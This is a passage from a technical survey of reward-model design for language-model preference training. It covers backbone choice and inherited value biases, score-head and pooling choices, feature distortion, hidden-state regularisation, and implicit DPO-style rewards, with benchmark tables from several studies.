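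The sample also confounds model family with size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore traced the difference to the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns by the log-probability that Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) each gave them as an answer. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions, so it existed before preference training.

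They then compared the two models over the whole vocabulary. As the solution of KL-penalised training implies, the log-ratio of any two language models can serve as a reward that would turn one into the other. In raw form this measure is dominated by junk. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ gets a log-ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, p and q:

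score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The junk token now scores almost zero, while a token that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score recovered those words.

Of more than 85,000 tokens scored on the change from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting token. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally widened with model size. Part of that widening may come from the measure, which gives more extreme scores when a model concentrates its probability on one answer.

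### How much preference data weakens the bias

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of the same two small models and kept all training settings identical. They trained them on either the 77,000 pairs of the Skywork preference set or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary again.

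With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then remained. Training moved both models in the expected direction. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". But most of the movement came early. By step 4,000 of 9,578, about 87% of token pairs in the Llama-based model and about 92% in the Gemma-based model were already in their final order. More passes over the same data would therefore probably have changed little.

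The amount of data mattered more than its source, which made little difference. With roughly 100,000 pairs or more, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models largely disappeared. This threshold may not hold elsewhere. A third backbone, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, started with a stronger tilt towards communion than Gemma, and its gap to the other two did not close even with the largest amount of data. A gap also persisted between two public reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs, using a method designed to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text.

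Pretraining could leave biases along many dimensions besides agency and communion, and preference data will correct only those that the comparisons cover. For example, a dataset full of coding questions provides almost no training signal to change how the model scores "Freedom" against "Love".

These experiments used single-word answers, although the 2025 work found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. The training runs used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues did not train policies on the resulting reward models, so the effect on a finished assistant is an inference. It is also unknown how the bias gets from the backbone's probabilities into the score, since the score head is new and starts from random weights. Still, the controlled runs leave little doubt that the choice of backbone affects which answers a reward model scores highly, and benchmark accuracy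 would not reveal this effect.

### Size and family

The best public data on model size come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025). They trained seven reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million pairs, using only the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares them with the best earlier open model on their list, which has 70 billion parameters. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, varies the style of the answers so that the better answer is more polished than the worse one in easy pairs and less polished in hard pairs.

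| Backbone | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 61.3 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 68.3 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 75.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 64.3 | 91.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 74.7 | 91.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 84.1 | 97.0 | 86.5 |
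| Earlier 70B model (Llama 3.1) | 73.8 | 76.5 | 92.1 | 54.0 |

Among the Qwen3 models, size makes almost no difference on the easy pairs and adds 15 points on the hard ones. A larger backbone seems mainly to help the reward model recognise a good answer written in a plain style. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of scaling in preference models, also found that the benefit of size depends on what is being judged. Larger backbones were steadily better at detecting deceptive features, and on questions with definite answers the gains appeared only in the larger models. Size brought no clear gain on subjective preferences, which makes sense if those labels mostly reflect the taste of a few people, since general knowledge can't predict that. The 2022 over-optimisation curves showed that larger reward models also withstand more optimisation.

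The returns from a larger backbone diminish in places. Each step up in the Qwen3 series adds less to the average than the one before (4.3, 2.6 and 1.5 points). Malik and colleagues gained 3.3 points on RewardBench 2 by going from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *GRAM-R²* (2025) studies reward models that write out their reasoning. There, enlarging the backbone of the model that produces the training rationales from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the RM-Bench score only from 74.3 to 74.8.

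Good data can let a small model outperform a much larger one. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats the earlier 70-billion one on average, and an 8-billion-parameter model passed the 70-billion one after training on 290,000 pairs from an early version of the dataset. Curation mattered more than volume. Liu and colleagues had people verify a small set of pairs, then had language models label many more, using similar verified pairs as examples. They then trained a reward model, looked for pairs resembling its mistakes, and repeated the cycle eight times. With this filtering, the average score rose from 71.0 to 79.0, and to 83.0 when they also reversed labels that looked wrong and kept those pairs. Without filtering, it rose only from 70.0 to 72.2, and a further 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing.

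A backbone's model family can matter as much as its size. On the curated data, a Gemma 3 backbone with 1 billion parameters averaged 76.3 and a Qwen2.5 backbone with 7 billion averaged 75.4. But no family is always best. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models of up to 10 billion parameters on one small preference set. Replacing the Llama 3 model, then the default choice, with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently ahead. In the Skywork table, however, Llama is well ahead of Qwen at 8 billion parameters.

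The same two reward models can even swap ranks between benchmarks. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that ask for a particular style, each with four responses of which only one fits. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B got 70.0% of pairs right and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B got 68.0%, although the Llama-based model leads by 6.5 points on the seven older benchmarks. The best of the 24 reward models tested picked the fitting response out of four less than half the time.

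A developer can't easily predict the best backbone from published benchmark scores. Ahrabian and colleagues found that several standard benchmarks correlated above 0.8 with reward-model accuracy, but the top models on those benchmarks often differed from the top reward models. Combining four benchmarks with the parameter count identified the top five to ten backbones better than any single benchmark did. Training a few candidates on the intended preference data is still the safer test.

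### Base model, instruction-tuned model or existing reward model

Most model families come as a series of checkpoints, one from each stage of training, and any of them can be the starting point for a reward model. Two groups compared checkpoints that all descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters:

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
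|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after preference tuning | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

Both groups found that the base model is the worst starting point for a reward model. In the first study, almost all of the improvement from instruction tuning came from safety, where accuracy rose from 65% to 85%, and from difficult chat questions, where it rose from 54% to 71%. Accuracy on easy chat questions was already 94% without instruction tuning.

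The two studies disagree about the later stages of training. Ahrabian and colleagues saw accuracy fall after instruction tuning, while Malik and colleagues saw hardly any change in the average, with factuality improving and safety getting worse. One likely reason is the amount of preference data. Ahrabian and colleagues used a single small dataset, which they named as a limitation, while Malik and colleagues used about 350,000 pairs, and with more data the starting model has less influence.

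The reward model's starting checkpoint also affects how much a policy improves when trained on its scores. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the instruction-tuned Tulu 3, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine reward models built on Tulu checkpoints, with training prompts like those used in PPO, raised the average to around 60, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 50 to 69. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had higher benchmark scores and chose better answers in best-of-16, but PPO with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. All of these models descend from the same pretrained network, so the mismatch between reward model and policy arose during later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage.

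That rule looks too strong. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 policy with their Llama-based reward model, and the policy's average on four chat benchmarks rose from 40.0 to 52.3. Their Qwen-based reward model raised a Llama policy's average from 33.2 to 38.2. The two groups used different tasks, and a much better reward model may make up for a mismatch in lineage. Shared lineage seems better treated as a possible advantage to test for, especially with PPO, than as a requirement.

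The last option is to start from an existing reward model. *WorldPM* trains one large preference model, then fine-tunes it on smaller datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples. This improved generalisation across seven benchmarks, by more than 5% on many subtasks. The approach suits developers with few comparisons of their own, but the new model will probably keep the old one's mistakes wherever the new data do not correct them. The practice is already common. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either built on the same earlier model or used very similar training data.

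### Freezing the backbone

A developer can also leave the backbone's weights as they are and train only the score head. With a linear head, the predicted probability that response A beats B is then

σ( w·(h_A − h_B) ),

where h_A and h_B are fixed hidden states and the constant b has cancelled. This is ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The developer needs to run the backbone only once per response and can store the results. For 77,000 pairs and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, they take up about 630 megabytes at two bytes per number, and training the head on them is quick even on modest hardware. With only 2,049 weights to learn, the head is also less likely to overfit a small dataset, and one backbone can serve many heads.

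A linear head on a frozen backbone can use only the differences that the hidden states already express along some direction. If the last hidden state doesn't encode whether the seventh step of a proof follows from the sixth, no choice of w will recover it. A head with more layers can combine features in more complicated ways, but it cannot restore missing information. Training the backbone as well removes this restriction. If the labeler preferred A, gradient descent moves h_A in the direction of w and h_B in the opposite direction, so the network can learn features that pretraining left weak or absent. With little data, though, training can also overwrite general features with quirks of the training pairs.

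LoRA adapters are a compromise between freezing the pretrained model and training all of it. The original weights stay fixed, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. Christian and colleagues used rank 32, at which an adapter for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 131,072 weights, about 3% of the original 4.2 million.

Freezing probably also preserves more of the inherited bias. The head could learn to ignore a feature that tracks agency or communion, but only if doing so helps it fit the comparisons, and it cannot separate that feature from others that the hidden state mixes with it. The closest evidence comes from the two public reward models, which kept a wide gap after training on 630,000 pairs with a method that protects the hidden states. The LoRA runs had mostly closed their gap by about 100,000 pairs. But the two cases also differ in data and loss,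 and Christian and colleagues call for more targeted experiments. They did not train a frozen version for comparison, so it remains uncertain how much freezing affects accuracy or bias. Because a frozen backbone cannot improve during reward training, the choice of checkpoint matters even more, and the poor results from pretrained base models are a good reason to start from an instruction-tuned one.

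## From hidden states to a score: readout position and score head

The backbone computes a hidden state at every token, but a reward model has to output one number for the whole response. The designer must therefore choose which hidden states to read and what kind of score head to apply to them.

### Finding the last token

Training code processes responses in batches, adding padding tokens to the shorter ones so that every sequence has the same length T. A batch of B sequences is then a B × T grid of tokens. The backbone turns this grid into a B × T × d block of hidden states, where d is the number of values in each, and a linear head turns the block into a B × T grid of scores. The reward model keeps only one score from each row. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, padded their sequences to 638 tokens when they reproduced OpenAI's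 work on summaries. At that length, with 64 pairs of responses in a batch and d = 4,096, the backbone would produce about 334 million values, and the reward model would keep 128 scores, one per response.

A response's score is the reward model's output at its last token. Huang and colleagues add an end-of-text token to every response and put the padding to its right. Their code finds the first padding token in each row and reads the score from the position before it. In one of their examples, the reward model's output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that. Only the output at the end-of-text token enters the loss, so the outputs at other positions aren't trained as scores. In their models, these other outputs were almost always negative.

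A common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token for padding as well. The search then stops at the response's real end-of-text token and selects the token before it, which would give 0.24 instead of 0.65 in the example. This does limited harm if the code makes the same mistake in training and in use, because the head learns to score that position. The problem is much worse in a conversation where every turn ends with the same token, because the search can stop inside the prompt. The hidden state there doesn't depend on the response, so every response to that prompt gets the same score. Huang and colleagues advise against the shortcut for another reason. Code that excludes padding from the fine-tuning loss would also exclude the end-of-text token, so the policy would never learn to stop writing.

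Reinforcement learning adds two more problems. First, the code pads prompts on the left so that each response starts right after its prompt, which means the search for padding has to begin after the prompt. Second, some responses hit the length limit and have no end-of-text token. Lambert warns that these truncated responses get unpredictable scores, and recommends scoring only responses that end properly and penalizing the others.

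The head also needs to read at a token that the backbone has learned to represent well. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) tested several readout positions on LLaMA-7B, using fewer than 200,000 comparisons for training. Reading at the last token of the text gave the highest accuracy, and reading at an end-of-sentence token placed after it was clearly less accurate. According to the paper, LLaMA had not seen that token in pretraining and could not learn a good hidden state for it from so little data.

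### Last token, mean or attention pooling

Instead of reading one position, a designer can combine several, which researchers call pooling. For hidden states h₁ to hₙ, the main options are

last token: z = hₙ

mean: z = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

attention: z = Σ βₜhₜ, with βₜ = exp(a·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(a·hₛ).

The score head then takes z as input. Attention pooling learns the vector a, which adds d parameters. It is the same as mean pooling when a is zero, and close to using only the last token's hidden state when a·hₜ is much larger at the last token than at any other.

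In a left-to-right model, each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so averaging the hidden states can give an early error much more influence on the score than a late one. If a 200-token solution goes wrong in its final five tokens, the error changes only five of the 200 hidden states. With a linear head, the score of the mean state equals the mean of the scores at each token, so those five scores would have to fall by 40 points each to lower the overall score by 1. An error in the first sentence can change almost every hidden state. Reading only the last token's hidden state avoids this problem, but the backbone then has to fit everything relevant about the response into one vector.

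In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) compared these options on three backbones, each trained on the same 40,500 human-labeled pairs. Their own system adds a few transformer layers after the backbone, applies all three kinds of pooling, and mixes the resulting scores with weights that depend on the prompt and response. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively better.

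| Backbone | RM-Bench: last token | Mean | Mixture | JudgeBench: last token | Mean | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 66.0 |

Neither last-token reading nor mean pooling wins consistently. On Phi, last-token reading scored 6 points higher on safety, and on Qwen3 4B with the extra layers it was better at safety and worse at mathematics. These results don't support Miao and colleagues' argument that last-token reading suits mathematics, where correctness depends on the final answer, and that the mean suits safety, where a violation can occur anywhere. The mixture's advantage seems to come largely from the extra layers. Without them, the Qwen3 4B mixture scored 69.8 on RM-Bench, about the same as plain mean pooling, and 62.6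 on JudgeBench, slightly worse than mean pooling.

In other comparisons, last-token reading does better than averaging or there is no difference. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, trained a reward model for images and video on a 4-billion-parameter backbone. Its average score over six benchmarks was 64.8% with last-token reading and 64.6% with the mean. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) measured how the choice affects the responses that best-of-n selects. On one set of harmful prompts, last-token reading lowered the share of unsafe responses from Llama 2 7B from 35.2% to 17.7%, while averaging raised it to 43.4%. On another set, the two methods gave nearly the same result. On this evidence, last-token reading is the safer default, though the right choice may vary with the backbone.

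### What a head can compute

The heads in use differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands. These are the weight counts for a hidden state of 4,096 values:

| Head | Weights |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | 4,097 |
| Multilayer perceptron: 1,024 units, then a linear layer | 4.2 million |
| Square layer with tanh, then a linear layer | 16.8 million |
| Gated feedforward block, as in the backbone's own layers, then a linear layer | about 134 million |
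| One transformer layer of width 512, after a projection | about 5.2 million |
| One transformer layer of full width | about 201 million |

A linear head computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the hidden state, so only the component of h along w affects the score. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, builds on this by treating the head as one direction in the space of hidden states, whereas an ordinary language model has a direction for each token in its vocabulary.

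A linear head can weigh features against each other but cannot make one depend on another. For example, suppose people prefer a blunt answer when they asked for bluntness and a polite one otherwise. Let u be 1 if the user asked for politeness and −1 for bluntness, and let p be 1 for a polite answer and −1 for a blunt one. The correct reward is the product u·p. If the hidden state contains u and p along two separate directions, a linear head can only compute a weighted sum of them, and no weights make this sum equal the product. A multilayer perceptron can do it with four units, because

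u·p = ( |u + p| − |u − p| ) / 2,

and two units that cut off negative values are enough to compute each absolute value.

This restriction matters much less when the backbone is trained too. Each backbone layer contains a large feedforward network, which can compute u·p and add the result to the hidden state along w. An extra layer in the head then adds one more nonlinear step to the several dozen already there. When the backbone is frozen, the head has to do all the combining itself.

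Even then the gain may be small if pretraining has already put the useful features in a linear form. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicted a policy's expected reward from the frozen hidden states of Qwen3 4B. A linear predictor's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 for seven multilayer perceptrons. The best perceptron had an average error of 0.117, slightly smaller than the linear predictor's 0.124. Predicting expected reward is a different task from comparing two responses, so these results are only indirect evidence about score heads.

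### Experiments on head design

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, added a score head to a 551-million-parameter language model and trained both together. They took the score from the final token and compared a plain linear head with 1,536 weights, a square layer with tanh (2.4 million) and a gated feedforward block (19 million). With a loss that pushes good and bad answers towards fixed scores, the three heads scored 56.5, 56.6 and 57.6 on reading comprehension, and 75.1, 75.1 and 75.2 on a set of language-understanding tasks. With a loss close to Bradley-Terry, the largest head gained almost 2 points on reading comprehension but lost 1 on language understanding, although they describe it as best on all the benchmarks. The largest head had about 12,000 times as many weights as the linear one, but improved results by at most a point or two. The tests mostly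 involved picking the correct answer from given options, which is easier to check than human preference but is a different task.

Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović also trained heads on frozen Qwen1.5 models. On reading comprehension, the head on the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 46.6, while choosing the answer that the same frozen model rated most probable scored 68.1. They conclude that the frozen hidden states lack rich enough features for long texts. But the network evidently has the information when it predicts the words of the answer, so it may just not collect it at the final token, where the head reads. The chat version, which had learned the format that ends each turn with this token, did better, at 53.3.

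In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for a larger head. They trained reward models for images and text on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with about 200,000 pairs, varying the head's number of layers and its activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. One such function is SiLU, which is smooth and common in recent language models.

| Layers in the head | Activation | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
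|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | none | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Two layers with SiLU beat the linear head by 5 to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues call the linear head the worst of all, but the four-layer head scored lower on the first benchmark. The head with two layers and no activation gives a rough idea of the noise. It can compute only what a single linear layer can, yet it scored 2.9 points higher than the single layer on the second benchmark. That difference must come from how training went, so a 5-point lead with apparently only one run per design is suggestive at best.

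*You Only Judge Once* later adopted the same two-layer SiLU design but found a much smaller advantage. The two-layer head averaged 64.8%, 0.8 points above a linear head, and fell to 60.5% with tanh instead of SiLU.

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, found the largest effect of head design with a frozen backbone, as one would expect. Their reward model judges reviewers' questions about scientific papers. Experts marked 572 questions for whether they took effort, cited evidence and engaged with the paper, and the model predicts each mark with a separate head. The backbone is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With it frozen, a multilayer perceptron head was right 62% of the time, or 65% when it read the average of the last 50 hidden states. A small transformer head reached 69% and 72%, respectively. Training the backbone as well added only 1 or 2 points, and reading the last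 128 states was no better than reading 50.

The transformer head cuts the averaged vector of 2,880 values into segments and uses these, instead of the response's tokens, as its input sequence. It is therefore a more elaborate way to combine features of a single vector. The dataset is also small, so if a fifth of the questions served as the test set, chance alone would shift each accuracy by about 4 points.

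Each of these four studies compared heads on a single backbone and measured only accuracy. Three of them also trained policies, but only with the head they had already chosen. *Pragma-VL* (2026) is a rare study that trained policies with different head designs. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language policy became far worse when trained with a reward model that had one two-layer head, but clearly improved with one that had parallel heads for separate attributes. The reward models were also trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of head design.

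### How a new head can distort the backbone

The score head starts from random weights. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI's code and draw them from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. If the values in a hidden state have a typical size of 1, the first scores have a standard deviation of about 1. The scores of two responses with unrelated hidden states would then typically differ by about 1.4, so the random weights alone could give one response an 80% chance of winning.

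Training moves the hidden states along the score head's weight vector w. Because w starts out random, the first updates change the backbone's features in a direction unrelated to quality. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves for a simple linear network that this can damage performance on unfamiliar data, even when the pretrained features are good and training is arbitrarily slow.

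For example, say the task is to predict x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained network already computes this sum as a feature. The head multiplies the feature by a number v, which starts at zero, and x₂ is zero in all the training data. Training only the head raises v to 1, which makes the prediction correct everywhere. If the feature is trained too, v and the weight on x₁ rise together until their product is 1, at v = 0.79 and a weight of 1.27. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always zero in training. The network then predicts x₁ + 0.79·x₂, which is correct on the training data but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 21%. Starting the head at zero therefore does not solve the problem.

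Training the head first solves the problem in this example. Once v equals 1, the error is zero, so further training doesn't change the feature. On ten image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that training all the weights gave 85% accuracy on familiar images and 59% on unfamiliar ones, while training only the head gave 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then all the weights improved on full training by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. The added first stage takes little compute.

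In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in reward models. They trained Gemma 2B on 8,000 to 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They then tested it on new pairs from that collection and on two unfamiliar datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The table includes their method, which adds a text-generation loss, and an ensemble that averages three reward models.

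| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Standard training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text-generation loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Standard training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
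| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Standard training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone improved accuracy on familiar data but lowered it by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, as the theory predicts. It made no difference on MT-Bench, so the evidence for distortion is weaker than the paper suggests. With 40,000 pairs or more, training the backbone gave higher accuracy on every test set. The frozen model hardly improved with 50 times more data, even though its head was a multilayer perceptron.

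### Keeping the language-model head

Yang and colleagues did not test training the head first. They instead keep the layer that an ordinary reward model throws away, the one that predicts the next token. Both this layer and the score head read the same hidden states, and training minimises

(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss,

with α = 0.01, or 0.001 when the score head is linear. The hidden states have to remain useful for writing text, which limits how far the reward loss can distort them. When the model is in use, only the score head matters.

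They tried three text-generation losses. The simplest raises the probability of the preferred response y:

−log σ( β · log π(y|x) ), with β = 0.1.

The second raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The third does the same but measures both probabilities against the original model's, which requires keeping a copy of that model in memory. The three performed about equally with 400,000 pairs, but the simplest performed best with 40,000.

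The unusual form of the simplest loss makes little difference in practice. A whole response has a very low probability, so log π(y|x) is a large negative number, and −log σ(z) is almost equal to −z when z is far below zero. The loss is therefore close to the standard fine-tuning loss multiplied by 0.1, and its total weight is about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Yang and colleagues got similar results when they used the standard loss directly with a weight of 0.001. This small weight is enough because the standard loss adds up over all the tokens in a response, while the reward loss is a single term.

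The theoretical argument for the method starts from a reward model that must fit the comparisons while keeping low the highest KL-penalised reward any policy could achieve. That maximum is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the normalising term in the exact solution π⋆. If rewards are shifted so that preferred responses average zero, β log Z(x) falls as those responses become more probable under π⋆. This gives the fine-tuning loss. In the derivation, the rewards completely determine π⋆, but the actual network replaces π⋆ with a separate output layer that shares only the hidden states with the score head, so the derivation motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

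The added loss helped most on unfamiliar data and with few training pairs. With 40,000 pairs, it improved results by 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.7 on familiar data. It also beat the three-model ensemble in all but one comparison, using one model instead of three. For a Mistral 7B backbone with a linear score head, it raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. Linear score heads matched or beat multilayer perceptrons in three of the four RewardBench comparisons and trailed by 0.1 in the fourth, which is further reason to doubt that a larger head helps in general.

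Yang and colleagues also tested the method by optimising against the reward models. They trained proxies of 2 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, then ran best-of-n with up to 405 samples and PPO without a KL penalty. In best-of-n with the 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold reward rose by about 1.5 with the added loss and 0.5 without it. Under PPO, the gold reward fell early in training for the standard proxies and kept rising for the regularised ones. Yang and colleagues still found an advantage after flipping a quarter of the labels. At each model size, GPT-4o judged 100 comparisons between a policy trained with the regularised reward model and one trained with the standard model. The regularised model's policy won 68 and lost 27 at 2 billion parameters, and won 73 and lost 21 at 7 billion.

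This is better evidence than accuracy alone, since it includes trained policies. Its main weakness is that the gold model uses the same Mistral backbone as the larger proxies and may make the same errors. This is less of a worry because the smaller proxies, which use Gemma, show the same pattern. The optimisation runs were short compared with those in the 2022 study, with best-of-n stopping at a KL divergence of 5, and the policy had only 2 billion parameters.

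No later controlled test has settled how much the method adds to a modern reward model. In their largest experiment, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B. The resulting model averaged 87.0 on RewardBench, against 84.7 for an earlier model with the same backbone and data. Miao and colleagues later tested one of the released 8-billion-parameter models. It scored 67.4 on RM-Bench and 62.0 on JudgeBench, against 70.1 and 62.3 for an early Skywork model of the same size, but the two had different training data. Preserving hidden states may also preserve the value biases a reward model inherits from pretraining.

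## Scores computed from a model's own log-probabilities

A reward model can do without a score head. The exact solution of KL-penalised training links a reward to its best policy π⋆ and the starting policy π₀:

r(x, y) = β · log( π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They define the reward of any language model π as

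r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where the reference model π_ref is normally a copy of π from before training. They then put this reward into the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adjust the weights of π to reduce it. The method, known as DPO, produces a policy and an implicit reward model in one network.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives responses A and B log-probabilities of −50 and −52. If the trained model gives them −45 and −57, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73%.

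In principle, this form can express any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can. Rafailov and colleagues prove this by subtracting β · log Z(x) from an arbitrary reward function. The result is β times a log-ratio, and it predicts the same preferences because the subtraction changes both responses' rewards by the same amount.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a policy is the exact KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward. Training the reference model on that reward with the same β would therefore only reproduce the policy. The implicit reward is more useful for scoring other text, such as best-of-n candidates or new pairs that need labels. This requires running both the policy and the reference model on every response, as in the *RMGAP* benchmark, while scoring with an explicit reward model requires running only one model.

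### The same network with a different readout

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same backbone and train on the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the score. The explicit model multiplies the hidden state after the last token by one weight vector w. The implicit model keeps the language model's output matrix, which has a separate row u for every token in the vocabulary. If h is the hidden state just before a token, that token's log-probability is

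u_token · h − log Σ exp( u_v · h ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The implicit reward adds these up over the response, subtracts the same total for the reference model and multiplies by β.

This small difference affects accuracy. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on three preference datasets, using three instruction-tuned models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On five other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

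### Does learning to verify require learning to generate?

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap cannot be explained by implicit reward models having a harder task. The task seems harder because an implicit reward model has to make a correct proof more probable to give it a high reward, so it seems to need to learn to write proofs as well as check them.

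They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if

P(correct response under π) ≤ P(correct response under π_ref) · exp(δ/β).

The proof constructs π by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is then exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one. Rescaling can only lower the probabilities, so the chance of a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ equals β. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, π would solve it fewer than three times in a billion, yet its implicit reward would rank every pair correctly.

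A model can rank responses perfectly without being able to generate correct ones, but separating all possible correct and incorrect responses by a wide margin nearly always requires that ability. A model that separates them by a margin of δ must also raise the odds of a correct response by at least a factor of exp(δ/β). With a margin of 1 and β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, that factor is about 10⁴³.

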